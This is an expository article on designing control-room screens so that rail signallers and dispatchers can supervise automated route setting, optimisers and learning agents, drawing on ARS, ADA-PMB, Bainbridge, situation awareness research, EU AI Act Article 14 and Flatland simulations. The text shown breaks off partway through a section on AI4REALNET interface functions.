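# Interface design for supervising automated decision systems in rail control rooms

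## Who supervises what in a rail control room

Operators in a rail control room direct trains over track they mostly cannot see. Screens show them where the trains are, and their controls change signals and move points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another. Software has long done part of this work. In Britain, it sets routes from the timetable and chooses between late trains at junctions. In Germany, a system on trial recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains. The operators therefore supervise both the trains and the software through the same screens.

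A signaller sets routes and authorises train movements in a defined area. A route is a path through track and points that the signalling locks for one train. A dispatcher decides the order and routing of trains over a longer line or a wider network, and instructs signallers. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe this split at the German infrastructure manager, where dispatchers usually give instructions by telephone. In Britain, signallers also decide the order of trains in their own area, while control staff take a wider view and settle matters such as cancellations, according to Balfe (2010) in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral thesis written during three years inside Network Rail. A signaller therefore supervises the British route-setting software, while the German system advises a dispatcher.

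### A late train approaches a junction

At Blackfriars Junction in London, for example, northbound trains arrive from either London Bridge or Elephant & Castle, then share the line into the central section. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* gives the running time to the junction as four minutes from London Bridge and three from Elephant & Castle. If a train stands too long at Elephant & Castle, someone has about three minutes to decide whether the next train from London Bridge should go first.

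The signaller watches a track diagram, a schematic of the tracks, signals, set routes and train positions. On the British screens in Balfe's thesis, tracks are grey lines and platforms are orange blocks. A set route turns white, coloured dots show the state of the signals, and a four-character code identifies each train. In 2J18, for example, 2 is the class of train, J is its route, and 18 distinguishes it from other trains on that route that day. Positions come mostly from track circuits, small currents in the rails that a train's wheels interrupt.

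The diagram shows clearly where trains are but gives little information about whether they are on time. The only sign that a stationary train is late, rather than standing for its booked minute, is that its code has not moved. To check for delays, the signaller uses a separate train-running system or a paper list of booked trains.

A time-distance graph has the opposite strengths. It plots each train as a line, with distance on one axis and time on the other. A stationary train's line runs parallel to the time axis, and a conflict appears as two lines showing movements that cannot both happen. In an example from Zieger and Richta, a solid line shows the current forecast for each train and a dashed line shows the movement their software recommends. Two trains are travelling in the same direction and one must overtake the other, while a third, coming towards them, has to wait at a passing place.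 A dispatcher can see from the lines where the third train will wait and for how long, which no track diagram shows.

But a graph with a single distance axis can show only one line of railway. The two approaches to Blackfriars need two graphs, or one with an awkward join, and a basic graph leaves out platforms, points and signals. The lines drawn on the graph are also forecasts, and an outdated forecast looks as certain as a current one. Zieger and Richta show how a forecast can become outdated at the border between two areas. The software for the first area plans for one train to overtake another, but the software for the second does not receive the change. The second graph therefore shows an oncoming train waiting a long time for trains to arrive in an order that will not occur.

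This decision is called regulation. According to Balfe, signallers weigh each train's class, speed, stopping pattern and existing delay, the next place where one train could pass another, whether a platform is free, and what went wrong last time. Financial penalties also affect the decision. Under the British rules of 2010, a regional train incurred no penalty if it reached its destination less than five minutes late (ten minutes for a long-distance train), and Balfe observes that signallers may be tempted to avoid delay that will be attributed to them, regardless of what is best for the network. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) describes dispatchers who still work from experience and simple rules of thumb, with very limited decision support.

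Traffic management systems are meant to fill that gap. They collect data from various systems, identify points of conflict and produce plans or options to deal with them, according to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy chapter from Britain's Office of Rail and Road. In the Blackfriars scheme that Modern Railways describes, the traffic management system would detect the overlong stop, but a five-minute window in its planning would keep it from passing a revised plan to the route-setting software in time. The signaller would therefore have to notice the stop and give the London Bridge train priority by hand, even though the track diagram shows time badly.

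### The safety layer and the decision layer

Whichever train the signaller picks, the interlocking, the safety system that prevents conflicting routes, keeps the other out of its path. It treats a request the same whether a person or a program makes it. In the 1800s it consisted of metal bars that blocked the wrong levers; later versions use relays or software. In modern control centres, a signal clears only when the track circuits show that the line is empty to a safety margin beyond the next stop signal and the points are confirmed to be in position.

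Rail control has two layers. The interlocking keeps trains apart, and the signaller, the dispatcher or their software chooses the order and routes of trains. A poor choice in the second layer normally delays trains by minutes, which is a large part of why a railway can let software set routes without being asked.

Signalling equipment should fail to a safe condition, so a broken track circuit shows its section as occupied and the interlocking blocks every route through it. To get trains moving again, the signaller authorises drivers by voice to pass through the section at very low speed. ORR calls such procedures degraded working and considers them vulnerable, because they have few engineering controls and depend on people following the process and communicating well. A signaller who misreads the diagram during degraded working has much less protection against the mistake than in normal working.

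Errors can also pass from one system to another through data. According to guidance on British automatic route setting listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the software uses data from the national timetable database without further human intervention. A wrong entry in that database may send a train the wrong way, but still over a locked route. Wrong data in the protective equipment, however, can compromise the protection itself. ORR gives the example of a train whose recorded braking capability is too high, so that automatic train protection, which should enforce the braking, cannot safely supervise its speed and stopping points.

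The rarest failures leave equipment in an unsafe state, such as when a track circuit fails to detect a train. ORR writes that at many signal boxes, noticing such a failure may depend on a signaller happening to look at the right part of the panel at the right time. Some permissions never pass through the interlocking. At Hockham Road in 2016, a supervisor gave a tractor driver permission to use a crossing as a train approached, and ORR lists the screens' insufficient overview of the area as one of the causes.

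### From levers to learning agents

The first steps in automation removed physical work. With lever frames, signallers moved the points and signals by hand. Push-button panels arrived in the 1950s, and computer screens followed in the 1980s. With all three, the signaller could still choose every route. Automatic routes, or auto-routes, remove some of the repetition. The signaller sets a route once, and every train that reaches its start gets the same route until the signaller cancels it.

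Automatic route setting (ARS), in use since about 1989, also takes over the choice between trains. It had reached 11 British signalling centres by the time of Balfe's thesis and is still spreading. *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success*, from the trade outlet Rail UK, reports that it was commissioned at the Three Bridges operations centre in December 2022. Balfe had to ask the engineers who designed ARS to confirm how it works, because nobody at Network Rail knew enough to check her account.

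When a train enters the area, ARS reads its code, looks up its timetable and lists the track it will need. It compares that list with the lists for other trains and keeps those that could conflict, because they use the same track in the same or opposite directions or cross each other's path. Every ten seconds it checks whether a train needs a route, aiming for two green signals ahead. If so, it calculates a weighted delay for each possible order, using priorities, current lateness and expected movements. Write D(i, j) for the weighted delay if train i goes before train j. ARS requests a route for i only if

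D(i, j) < D(j, i) for every train j that conflicts with i,

and only if the route is available. Otherwise it repeats the check ten seconds later. Suppose an express going first would cost two weighted minutes, and a stopping train going first would cost five. The express gets the route.

ARS decides only at the moment it acts, so it has no plan for the screen to display. The signaller sees a route turn white and can query ARS about a train, but often learns little from doing so. To restrain ARS, the signaller can switch it off in part of the area, remove a single train from its control, or place a marker called a reminder on a signal to prevent any route to or from it.

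ADA-PMB, the German optimiser that Zieger and Richta describe, considers all the trains in an area together, often about 20 minutes ahead, and has up to 60 seconds for each calculation. It produces a plan that can be displayed, but it does not set routes. In an example from its planned screen design, a punctual train is in the way of a faster one that is three minutes late. A warning symbol marks the conflict, and a click brings up a recommendation to let the faster train overtake. The dispatcher can accept or reject the recommendation. If the dispatcher accepts it, the signaller has the same choice.

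Research systems shift decision-making again. In *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management*, each train identifies the traffic near it and generates possible strategies, and the control centre combines the selected ones into a single plan. The paper says that nobody has yet convincingly applied such a system to railway traffic. Other researchers train software, called a learning agent, by trial and error in simulated traffic. Training determines how the agent chooses, and the agent may receive data on only part of the network. Zieger and Richta use machine learning to speed up the optimiser's search, but chose not to rely on it for the recommendations because its solutions are hard to explain and an infrastructure manager must be able to show that it treats competing train companies equally.

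### How much of the task the machine performs

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating automation separately for four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) rather than on a single scale from manual to automatic. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson adapted the idea to signalling in *Impact of Automation*, with five levels for each stage.

| Level | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
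|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human gathers everything manually | Human analyses everything | Human makes every decision | Human carries out every action |
| Low | Human gathers with help from IT | Computer identifies immediate needs for control | Computer helps to keep decisions safe | Computer assists physical labour |
| Medium | Human and computer share the work | Computer adds basic prediction | Computer applies basic rules to competing demands | Computer carries out actions that need no decision |
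| High | Computer supplies most information | Computer adds advanced prediction | Computer makes complex decisions in normal circumstances | Computer carries out most actions |
| Full | Computer collects all information | Computer makes a full prediction from all required data | Computer makes complex decisions in all conditions | Computer carries out all actions |

On a modern workstation, automation of information gathering rates high for manual working, auto-routes and ARS, because the screen supplies most of what the signaller needs. Under manual working, the computer does no analysis. Automation of decisions rates low rather than "none" because the interlocking helps keep them safe, and automation of actions rates low because motors move the points but the signaller selects each route. Auto-routes also detect that a train has arrived and raise the automation of actions to medium, but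 the signaller still checks the timing and looks for conflicts. ARS rates considerably higher for analysis and decisions, and can carry out almost all the actions required.

These ratings are informed judgements. In her thesis, Balfe had used differently worded levels and rated the workstations with ARS only medium for gathering information and low for analysing it, because ARS deals with conflicts only as they occur. She also doubted whether so much automated decision-making was appropriate without better analysis and feedback to support it.

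ADA-PMB fits the table less well. It predicts and analyses a great deal, but a dispatcher makes the decision, which is then carried out by telephone. The table's deciding column has no level for software that recommends one option and waits. An older scale by Sheridan, which Balfe reproduces, distinguishes software that acts only on approval from software that acts unless someone vetoes it in time. The difference is large for a supervisor, because the second kind of software will act if the supervisor does not respond.

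### Awareness, trust and reliance

*Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) applies Endsley's definition of situation awareness to accelerator control rooms. The definition has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At Blackfriars, the signaller perceives that the train is still at Elephant & Castle, understands that it will miss its turn at the junction, and anticipates that the London Bridge train will stop at a red signal unless somebody changes the order of the trains. The track diagram supports perception well but hardly helps with anticipation. Situation awareness is difficult to measure, and Balfe and her co-authors left it out of their experiment mainly because they knew of no validated tool for measuring it in rail signalling.

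Trust is a belief about what the automation will do and how well. Balfe distinguishes two grounds for trust that people often confuse. A system is reliable if it functions consistently and competent if it does the job correctly. For example, ARS can set routes all day without a fault and still put the wrong train first after a platform closes.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation act or following its suggestion. It tends to accompany trust, but not always. A German dispatcher may find a recommendation sensible and still not carry it out, because that requires searching for the trains on another screen and then making a telephone call. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused for this reason when conflicts accumulate.

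Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do in the circumstances. A signaller over-relies on ARS when they leave it to route trains around a closed platform, a situation its algorithms may not cover. They under-rely on it when they take punctual trains out of ARS on a quiet morning and set each route by hand, which leaves them less attention for the telephone. The same signaller could do both in one shift, since what ARS can do changes with the traffic.

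### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Design theory can specify what a screen should provide, based on what psychologists know about attention and decision-making. The evidence for it is often expert agreement. For example, Balfe drew twelve principles of good automation from the literature and had 22 human-factors professionals compare them in pairs. The comparisons showed which principles specialists value most, but not whether signallers work better with them. A prototype also shows that the information can fit on a screen and, if it runs on real software, that the software can supply it.

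Only experiments isolate causes well. Balfe and her co-authors ran the same traffic in a simulator three times, changing only whether signallers used manual working, auto-routes or ARS. But they had six signallers, and they chose a platform closure as the disruption because it needed little telephoning and no application of the rule book. This made the three conditions easier to compare but left out degraded working, where mistakes are most dangerous.

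*Understanding is key*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports a study in which researchers watched experienced operators in four signalling centres for 90 minutes and coded what they did. Field observation of this kind can show how people use a system on real shifts, which simulator studies leave out. It is less able to explain why they use it that way, because traffic, track layout and the quality of the timetable data differ between workstations.

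Pilot reports can show that a system runs on live data and where it gets stuck in daily work. Staff of the organisation introducing the system often write these reports, which cannot show how much delay the system saved without a comparison. Accident investigations can trace how a particular display contributed to a particular collision in more detail than any other source, but they do not count the shifts on which the same display did no harm.

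## Design principles for the supervisor's screen

Theories about what a supervisor's screen should contain start from the work that automation leaves to a person. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of that work, with examples mostly from process plants and aircraft. One irony it describes is that designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can, but still rely on the operator for the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, such as noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

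Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. This let them build up what she called working storage, which consists of predictions and decisions already made rather than raw readings. A signaller who switches off ARS in part of the area needs similar knowledge immediately: which trains are waiting for a route, the order in which the software would have sent them, and which it was holding back for another. British screens cannot show that order because ARS has no stored plan.

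Bainbridge also argued that nobody can keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so rare faults need an audible alarm. The evidence for this limit came from laboratory studies, and Balfe doubts that it applies to control rooms. She cites an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which attention did not decline. The size of the area a signaller supervises seems a stronger reason for alarms, since no one can look everywhere at once.

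Bainbridge also notes that operators can monitor automatic control more easily if target values appear beside actual ones. A signaller's screen should therefore show the booked time and order of trains beside the actual ones. She warns that automation can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. A route-setting program that keeps reordering late trains could similarly make decisions that each look reasonable while the total delay grows, so the screen should show the trend in delay as well as the latest decision.

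The most serious irony Bainbridge identifies is that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. On this argument, some apparent display problems are problems with the algorithm.

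### From awareness to the structure of the work

Designers can use the three parts of situation awareness as a checklist. For perception, the screen has to show positions, signals, delays and closed track, and how old each item of data is. For understanding, it has to show how those facts relate, since a four-minute delay hardly matters unless another train needs the junction in that time. For anticipation, it has to show forecasts and their consequences.

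The checklist does not say which facts deserve the space. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, answers that question by analysing the work itself. The aim is to make the limits on what is possible visible, so that operators can reason about situations the designers never foresaw. The analysis is a means-ends hierarchy, usually with five levels. For a junction it might run as follows:

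- **Purpose:** trains reach their destinations safely and on time.
- **Priorities and limits:** the separation between trains, the delay to each, and how much traffic the junction can take in an hour.
- **Functions:** ordering trains, routing them and protecting them.
- **Equipment:** points, signals, track circuits, platforms, and trains with their speeds and braking.
- **Physical layout:** where all of this is and how long each piece of track is.

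Each level is the reason for the level below it and the means to the level above it. A signal is at red to keep a stopping train out of the junction. The stopping train waits because an express would lose more time, and that matters because the railway aims to run trains punctually. A track diagram shows the bottom two levels well, but it shows almost nothing of the second level from the top, where the signaller weighs one train against another.

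A display derived from this hierarchy could show time at the junction as a strip, with a block for each train that needs to use it. The signaller could see whether a gap is long enough for a train, and could see every train order that fits, including those the software had not chosen. Balfe summarises related advice from Rasmussen and Vicente, who recommended in 1989 that operators have tools for trying out an action before committing to it, and that limits be visible while the effects of an action are still reversible. In signalling, this could mean letting the signaller swap two blocks on the strip and see the resulting delays before any route changes.

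The method suits railways less well than boilers, where physical laws fix the relations between temperature, pressure and flow. Train lengths and braking distances are physical too, but timetables, priorities and financial penalties are human rules, and two analysts might reasonably place them differently in the hierarchy. The hierarchy also describes only the railway. Unless the analysts add the automation, even a very good ecological display could leave a signaller guessing what ARS will do.

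### Showing what the automation does, why, and what next

Transparency is the extent to which an interface lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. British screens use colour to show part of what the automation is doing. A train's code is blue if ARS is routing the train to its timetable, pink if the train is outside ARS, and brown if the signaller has given ARS a special or contingency plan for it.

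Balfe cites research suggesting that, to understand the "why", operators need to know the criteria the computer uses, but not how each algorithm works. A signaller could use the explanation "held for a late express" but would gain little from the full delay calculation. To answer "what next", the screen needs to show the planned action, when it will happen, and how firm the plan is.

In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi apply a list of ten challenges by Klein and colleagues to railways. According to that list, automation should also make it clear when it is approaching its limits. For ARS, that could mean marking every train booked into a platform that has just closed, so that the operator can deal with those trains before the first wrong route appears.

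A learning agent's decisions are harder to explain because the agent may have less information than the supervisor. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) give the standard mathematical model in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*. The network is in some state s, but the agent receives only an observation o. After an action a leads to a new state s′, the probability of each observation is O(o | s′, a). Two different states can produce the same observation, and an agent that uses only the current observation must then treat them alike. A supervisor who sees a blocked line on the track diagram may assume that the agent also has this information. The screen therefore has to show what the agent observed alongside the network's actual state.

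### What ten users said about ARS

Balfe, Wilson, Sharples and Clarke interviewed 10 ARS users about how well they understood the system. Their article, *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), reports the interviews and lists 12 principles. According to Balfe's thesis, eight of the users were working signallers from five signalling centres in London, southern England and Scotland, each with at least five years' experience of such centres. The other two were former signallers with more than 80 years in railway operations between them. Most interviews lasted between 40 minutes and an hour, and took place at the workstation so that interviewees could point to examples.

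All the signallers knew that ARS sets routes by matching trains to a timetable. They knew much less about how it resolves conflicts. One thought it stopped every train and then worked out which should go first. Another said ARS could treat the same late train differently on two consecutive days, though he suspected there was a reason he had missed. A third said it still surprised him after 17 years of working with it.

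Balfe analysed the interviews together with eight that other researchers had filmed at Liverpool Street in 1999. Predictability came up most often, with 53 comments from 12 people, followed by workload with 37 comments and understanding with 23. These counts partly reflect what the interviewers asked, so they are a rough guide to what bothers signallers most.

Balfe attributes the difficulty to the little feedback ARS provides and the complex algorithms it uses to decide between trains. One interview supports the second reason. At that signaller's centre, ARS followed the timetable and did not resolve conflicts, because there had been no money to program the junctions. He found it very predictable. It had recently surprised him by sending a train an unexpected way, but when he checked, the timetable had changed and the route was correct. He is one signaller at one centre, so other differences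 between the workstations could explain why he found ARS predictable.

Signallers can query ARS about a train, and they had learned which answers to believe. One trusted the answer that ARS was holding a train until a certain time, but not the answer that another train had priority. Another signaller got the answer that a freight train was waiting for a second train, but 30 seconds later ARS set the freight train's route. That answer was probably correct when it appeared, since ARS recalculates every ten seconds, but the screen presented a provisional result in the same way as a settled one.

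Most of the signallers controlled ARS with reminders, because placing one was quicker than taking a train out of ARS. Both former signallers objected to this, because a reminder is a safety device that may be protecting people working on the track. A signaller who spends the day placing and removing reminders to manage delays may eventually remove one that is protecting somebody. No signaller seemed to have ever used the contingency plans for blocked lines. The plans rarely matched the situation, and signallers had no time to look them up.

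Responsibility also affected what people did. Most considered themselves responsible for running the trains, but one explained that if he overrode a bad decision by ARS, any delay would count as his. Better information would not necessarily make him intervene, because he already knew the decision was bad.

The article concludes that signallers had developed largely successful ways of coping despite their limited understanding. The interviews are consistent with this, but they record how well signallers believed they could predict ARS. The researchers did not collect written predictions from signallers and compare them with what ARS did next.

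### Twelve principles, grouped by what they demand of a screen

The 12 principles include requirements for displays, controls and software. Separating these requirements shows how much a better screen could achieve. The right-hand column is based on Balfe's recommendations for future signalling systems.

| Demand | Principles | What it would mean in signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Show the railway, now and ahead | Visible; proactive control | Put lateness on the main screen and coming conflicts on a time-distance graph |
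| Show the automation | Observable; understandable | Show its analysis and intentions without a query for each train |
| Let the operator direct it and recover from mistakes | Directable; accountable; error resistant; error tolerant | Let the signaller set priorities and lock a decision; show the delay each option would cause; flag missing timetable data |
| Improve what lies behind the screen | Reliable; competent; robust; protection against skill loss | Keep faults rare, make better decisions, cope with disruption, and give operators practice |

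No display can supply the last group. Balfe suggests considering simpler automation, such as running trains in timetable order or first come, first served, partly because signallers could predict it. They would understand it better but get less help from it, because they would have to resolve more conflicts themselves.

Golightly and Dadashi list only ten of the principles, omitting the two about errors. They apply the list to controllers who replan services after a major failure, and find that these controllers need to change the assumptions behind a plan repeatedly as news arrives. A screen that explains one finished plan well would not be enough for them. Golightly and Dadashi also warn that people may not use a tool in an emergency if they never use it on ordinary days, which supports putting disruption controls on the everyday screen.

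The interviews support the principles less strongly than they may appear to. Balfe drew the 12 principles in the thesis from the literature, and used some of the same ideas, including competence, predictability and accountability, to plan the interview questions. The signallers' complaints show that the principles apply to ARS, but the interviews did not test whether a system that follows the principles works better.

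### Two trains, one junction

Suppose an express and a stopping train are approaching a junction that only one can cross at a time. If the express goes first, the stopping train waits three minutes. If the stopping train goes first, the express waits two. Let each minute of delay count double for the express. (These weights are invented, and the real ones in ARS are more complicated.) The weighted delays are then:

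express first: 1 × 3 = 3

stopping train first: 2 × 2 = 4

The software favours the express, since 3 is less than 4. Now suppose the express loses another x minutes on its approach. If it still goes first, the stopping train waits 3 + x minutes. If the stopping train goes first, the express waits only 2 − x. The two totals are equal when

3 + x = 2(2 − x), so x = 1/3.

A loss of just over 20 seconds reverses the decision. A program that recalculates every ten seconds could therefore favour the express at one glance and the stopping train at the next, while applying the same rule. This may be what some of the signallers experienced as inconsistency.

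To supervise this decision, the signaller needs to see several things:

- **For perception:** where both trains are, how late each is, whether either already has a route through the junction, and whether ARS controls both.
- **For understanding:** that the trains conflict, that the express is favoured because its delay counts double, and that the margin is small.
- **For anticipation:** when the software will request the route, where the stopping train will wait and for how long, and that a further 20 seconds' delay to the express would change the order.

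The signaller also needs three separate controls. *Hold* would stop the software from setting either route until the signaller releases it, which is useful while waiting for news of a fault. An active hold should stay conspicuous, because a forgotten one will stop trains. *Change* would put the stopping train first and lock that choice so the next recalculation could not undo it. With ARS, the signaller can get the same result by taking a train out of automatic control and setting its route by hand. *Forbid* would block a route for every train, for instance because people are working on the track. Reminders are meant for this, and Balfe recommends a different marker, called an inhibitor, for holding trains back to manage delays.

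These controls are useful only if the signaller can use them in time. One signaller filmed in 1999 was still placing reminders when ARS set the route he was trying to block. The most useful addition to the screen might be a countdown to the software's next action, with the hold control beside it.

### Where the principles conflict

Showing everything from the junction example for every pair of trains would make the screen unreadable. Balfe recommends putting lateness on the main display while avoiding clutter. One compromise is to show lateness only for late trains, but the screen would then need to distinguish punctual trains from those with missing data. Hiding details behind a click would mean more querying, and one of the interviewed signallers complained about constantly having to query ARS.

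Early warnings give the signaller more choices, but forecasts are less accurate further ahead. In a hypothetical shift, 200 pairs of trains might conflict and 10 actually will. If warnings five minutes ahead catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of the other 190 pairs, there are nine or ten false warnings, and about half of all warnings are right. If warnings 20 minutes ahead also catch nine but wrongly flag 20%, there are 38 false warnings, and only about one warning in five is right. Bainbridge cautioned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators. A designer could show distant conflicts quietly on the graph and reserve sound for those that need action now, though someone would still have to choose the threshold.

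Reading an explanation leaves less time to make the decision. A signaller at Blackfriars may have three minutes, which is enough for a short reason but perhaps not for a comparison of several options with arguments for each. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they made the decision anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A fuller explanation could make this worse if it encourages operators to check every recommendation.

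Better automation also gives operators less practice. Balfe found no evidence that ARS had eroded signallers' skill in deciding between trains, and thought this was probably because its weaknesses made them step in so often. A more competent successor would remove that practice. Bainbridge had already argued more generally that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

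Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to the main remedies used in human factors. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation can also increase the problem they are supposed to solve. The inhibitor could plausibly do the same. It would separate delay management from safety, but it would also add another marker that a tired signaller could confuse with the first.

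### How often designers check with operators

*Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reviews 81 studies, found through four databases, on how operators work with AI-based advice, and examines 25 recent ones in depth. Twenty of the 25 dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and seven with explainability. Only three studies covered all three topics, although an operator who gets a recommendation needs all three together.

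Only two of the 25 studies concerned railways, so the review is more informative about control rooms in general than about rail. Eleven studies involved users in evaluating the system, and only three of those also involved them in designing it. By the review's own count, 14 of the 25 studies combined design with evaluation, although its discussion calls them a minority. The more convincing criticism is that much of the evaluation did not involve users.

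### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these principles into legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. Developers must build such systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use (reprinted in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*). Overseers must be able to interpret the system's outputs, intervene and stop it. The design must also help them guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. ARS already gives signallers a way to stop it, but it would struggle to meet the requirement that they can interpret its outputs.

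Article 14 may not apply directly to a rail control room. The Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways. The Act covers rail through Section B of Annex I, which lists the EU directive on railway interoperability. The text adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 14 directly to products under Section B, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain future rail rules on AI safety components. Software that only chooses the order of trains, and leaves protection to the interlocking, might not count as a safety component. The British ARS is outside EU law.

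The European Commission's *Article 14* page incorporates the July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), these amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether Article 14 applies to a rail system under Section B depends on new rail rules, so it does not apply automatically on either date.

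Even where the article applies directly, it may not change the screen much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, by focusing on the providers of AI systems, the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider might add a warning about over-reliance to the manual but keep a display that makes accepting a suggestion much easier than questioning it.

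### Predictions that only a test can settle

The theories sometimes predict opposite results from the same change, such as adding a screen that always shows what ARS intends to do with each train. Balfe expects better feedback to reduce unnecessary interventions, because signallers would no longer step in just to be safe. Bainbridge's account suggests they might intervene more, because they would have many more decisions to check and disagree with. In the junction example, they would also see the intended order switch back and forth, which could make them trust ARS less even though it was working correctly.

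Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving the same signallers comparable traffic with and without the display, then counting interventions and measuring delay. The test would have to include some bad decisions by the software, because otherwise a display that led signallers to accept every decision would score best.

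## Prototype screens for supervising learning agents

Researchers still develop learning agents for trains mainly in simulators, and the screens for supervising those agents are prototypes too. Several use Flatland, an open-source simulator that began at the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB). A speaker at the open-source software conference FOSDEM said in *The Flatland Framework* (2025) that SBB had turned to machine learning about six years earlier. Neither conventional optimisation nor human operators could easily reschedule a whole country's trains within minutes. SBB runs more than 10,000 trains a day over 13,000 switches, according to the Flatland Association's *Welcome to Flatland*.

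Flatland represents a railway as a grid. Each track cell lets a train leave only in certain directions. Each train has its own agent, which receives an observation at every time step and chooses one of five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. The simulator then moves the trains. In the simplest setting, a moving train covers one cell per step, but trains can also have different speeds and schedules with intermediate stops.

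Trains break down at random and stop for a limited time. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) used breakdowns of 20 to 50 steps and lowered their probability from 1/900 with 10 trains to 1/7,200 with 80. If that probability applies to each train at each step, the whole fleet has about one breakdown every 90 steps in both cases, so the larger test is harder because of congestion rather than more frequent breakdowns.

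A common failure in Flatland is deadlock, in which trains block one another and cannot move for the rest of the run. In the simplest case, two trains travelling in opposite directions meet on a single track. An interlocking would prevent a collision but would not guarantee that every train could reach its destination. Flatland leaves out much of a dispatcher's work. Castagna and colleagues assume that there are enough staff and vehicles, and that messages between trains always arrive.

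### What an agent receives

An agent's observation contains only the data its designers pass to it. Flatland's developers have used three main forms of observation, and each omits information a supervisor might expect the agent to have.

A global observation covers the whole grid, including every train's position, but it omits what the other agents are about to do, because all the agents choose their actions at the same time. It is also large. The map for the 80-train test has 1,050 cells, most of which are barely relevant to any one train's next decision.

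A local-grid observation covers only a window of cells around the train. It omits a broken-down train just outside the window, even if that train is blocking the only way forward. Distance on the grid can also be misleading, because two tracks may run side by side for a long way without connecting.

A tree observation follows the track ahead and splits wherever the train could take more than one route. This suits railways better than a square window, but designers have to limit the tree's depth. The tree may also omit a train approaching the same junction from another direction, unless the observation includes a forecast of that train's path.

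Forecasts can also make an agent's observation differ from the true state of the railway. In Castagna and colleagues' system, an agent's observation depends partly on its forecast of its train's position. Because other agents act independently, that forecast can be wrong even if all the data behind it was correct. This is one reason the researchers limited the tree to a depth of two. Looking further ahead would have taken longer to compute and added inaccurate information.

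A supervisor would need to tell missing data from a wrong forecast, because they call for different responses. If the agent never received notice of a track closure, someone has to enter it. If the agent expected a train that is running late, briefly holding the train it controls may be enough. A screen could shade track outside the agent's observation and mark forecast positions with hollow symbols, so that neither looks like a confirmed fact.

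### Separate decisions about timing and routing

Earlier Flatland agents usually learned one policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, for the whole journey. Castagna and colleagues found that this gave agents plenty of practice at following track but little at deciding when to set off, even though a badly timed departure can block a whole line. Flatland has no separate action for departing, so a waiting train enters the network when its agent chooses to go forward, and fewer than 15% of forward actions were departures.

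The Maze-Flatland system has two policies: one decides when a train enters the network, and the other takes over once the train is moving. The researchers call the first decision "dispatching", but it is much narrower than a human dispatcher's job because the policy chooses only between *Dispatch* and *Wait*. The dispatching policy's inputs include how full the network is, how much time remains, and how far the waiting train's two shortest paths overlap with the likely paths of trains already running.

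At a switch, the routing policy chooses between the planned path, an alternative path and stopping. It receives details of the track up to the next decision point and, beyond that, only distances, travel costs and whether there is a deadlock. It also receives the observations of up to two other trains that the train might meet. A breakdown further ahead may therefore be missing from the data, unless it affects one of those two trains.

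The researchers trained both policies to imitate a search program that tried out sequences of actions in the simulator. They discarded the examples of trains that failed to arrive. They then tested the system on 50 simulated runs at each of five levels, with 7 to 80 trains.

With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planner brought the most trains to their destinations, but Maze-Flatland did comparatively better as traffic grew. With 80 trains, about half arrived, more than under any of the four methods it was compared with, and on average no more than four were deadlocked. But delays rose with traffic. The comparison may have favoured Maze-Flatland because every train ran at the same speed. Two of the other methods had been designed and tested with mixed speeds, and both performed worse here than in their original tests.

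Many trains in the busiest test never departed. Maze-Flatland has no action for cancelling a train, so these cancellations resulted from repeated decisions to wait. Each *Wait* postponed departure by one step, until too little time remained for the journey. A supervisor who could see only the current action would have no warning. Suppose a run ends at step 200 and a train needs at least 60 steps to reach its destination. It has to leave by step 140, so at step 130 the screen should show that it can wait only 10 more steps. On a real railway, the deadline might be the end of the driver's shift or the last connection of the evening.

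### Four ways an interface could support the operator

Maze-Flatland came out of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for railways, electricity grids and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's view of how people and AI should share decisions. It gives an interface four functions: transparency, exploration, animation and mirroring.

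As in the design theories described earlier, transparency means giving the operator help they can interpret. When Maze-Flatland keeps a train waiting, the screen might show which running train the waiting train's path overlaps with, and where.

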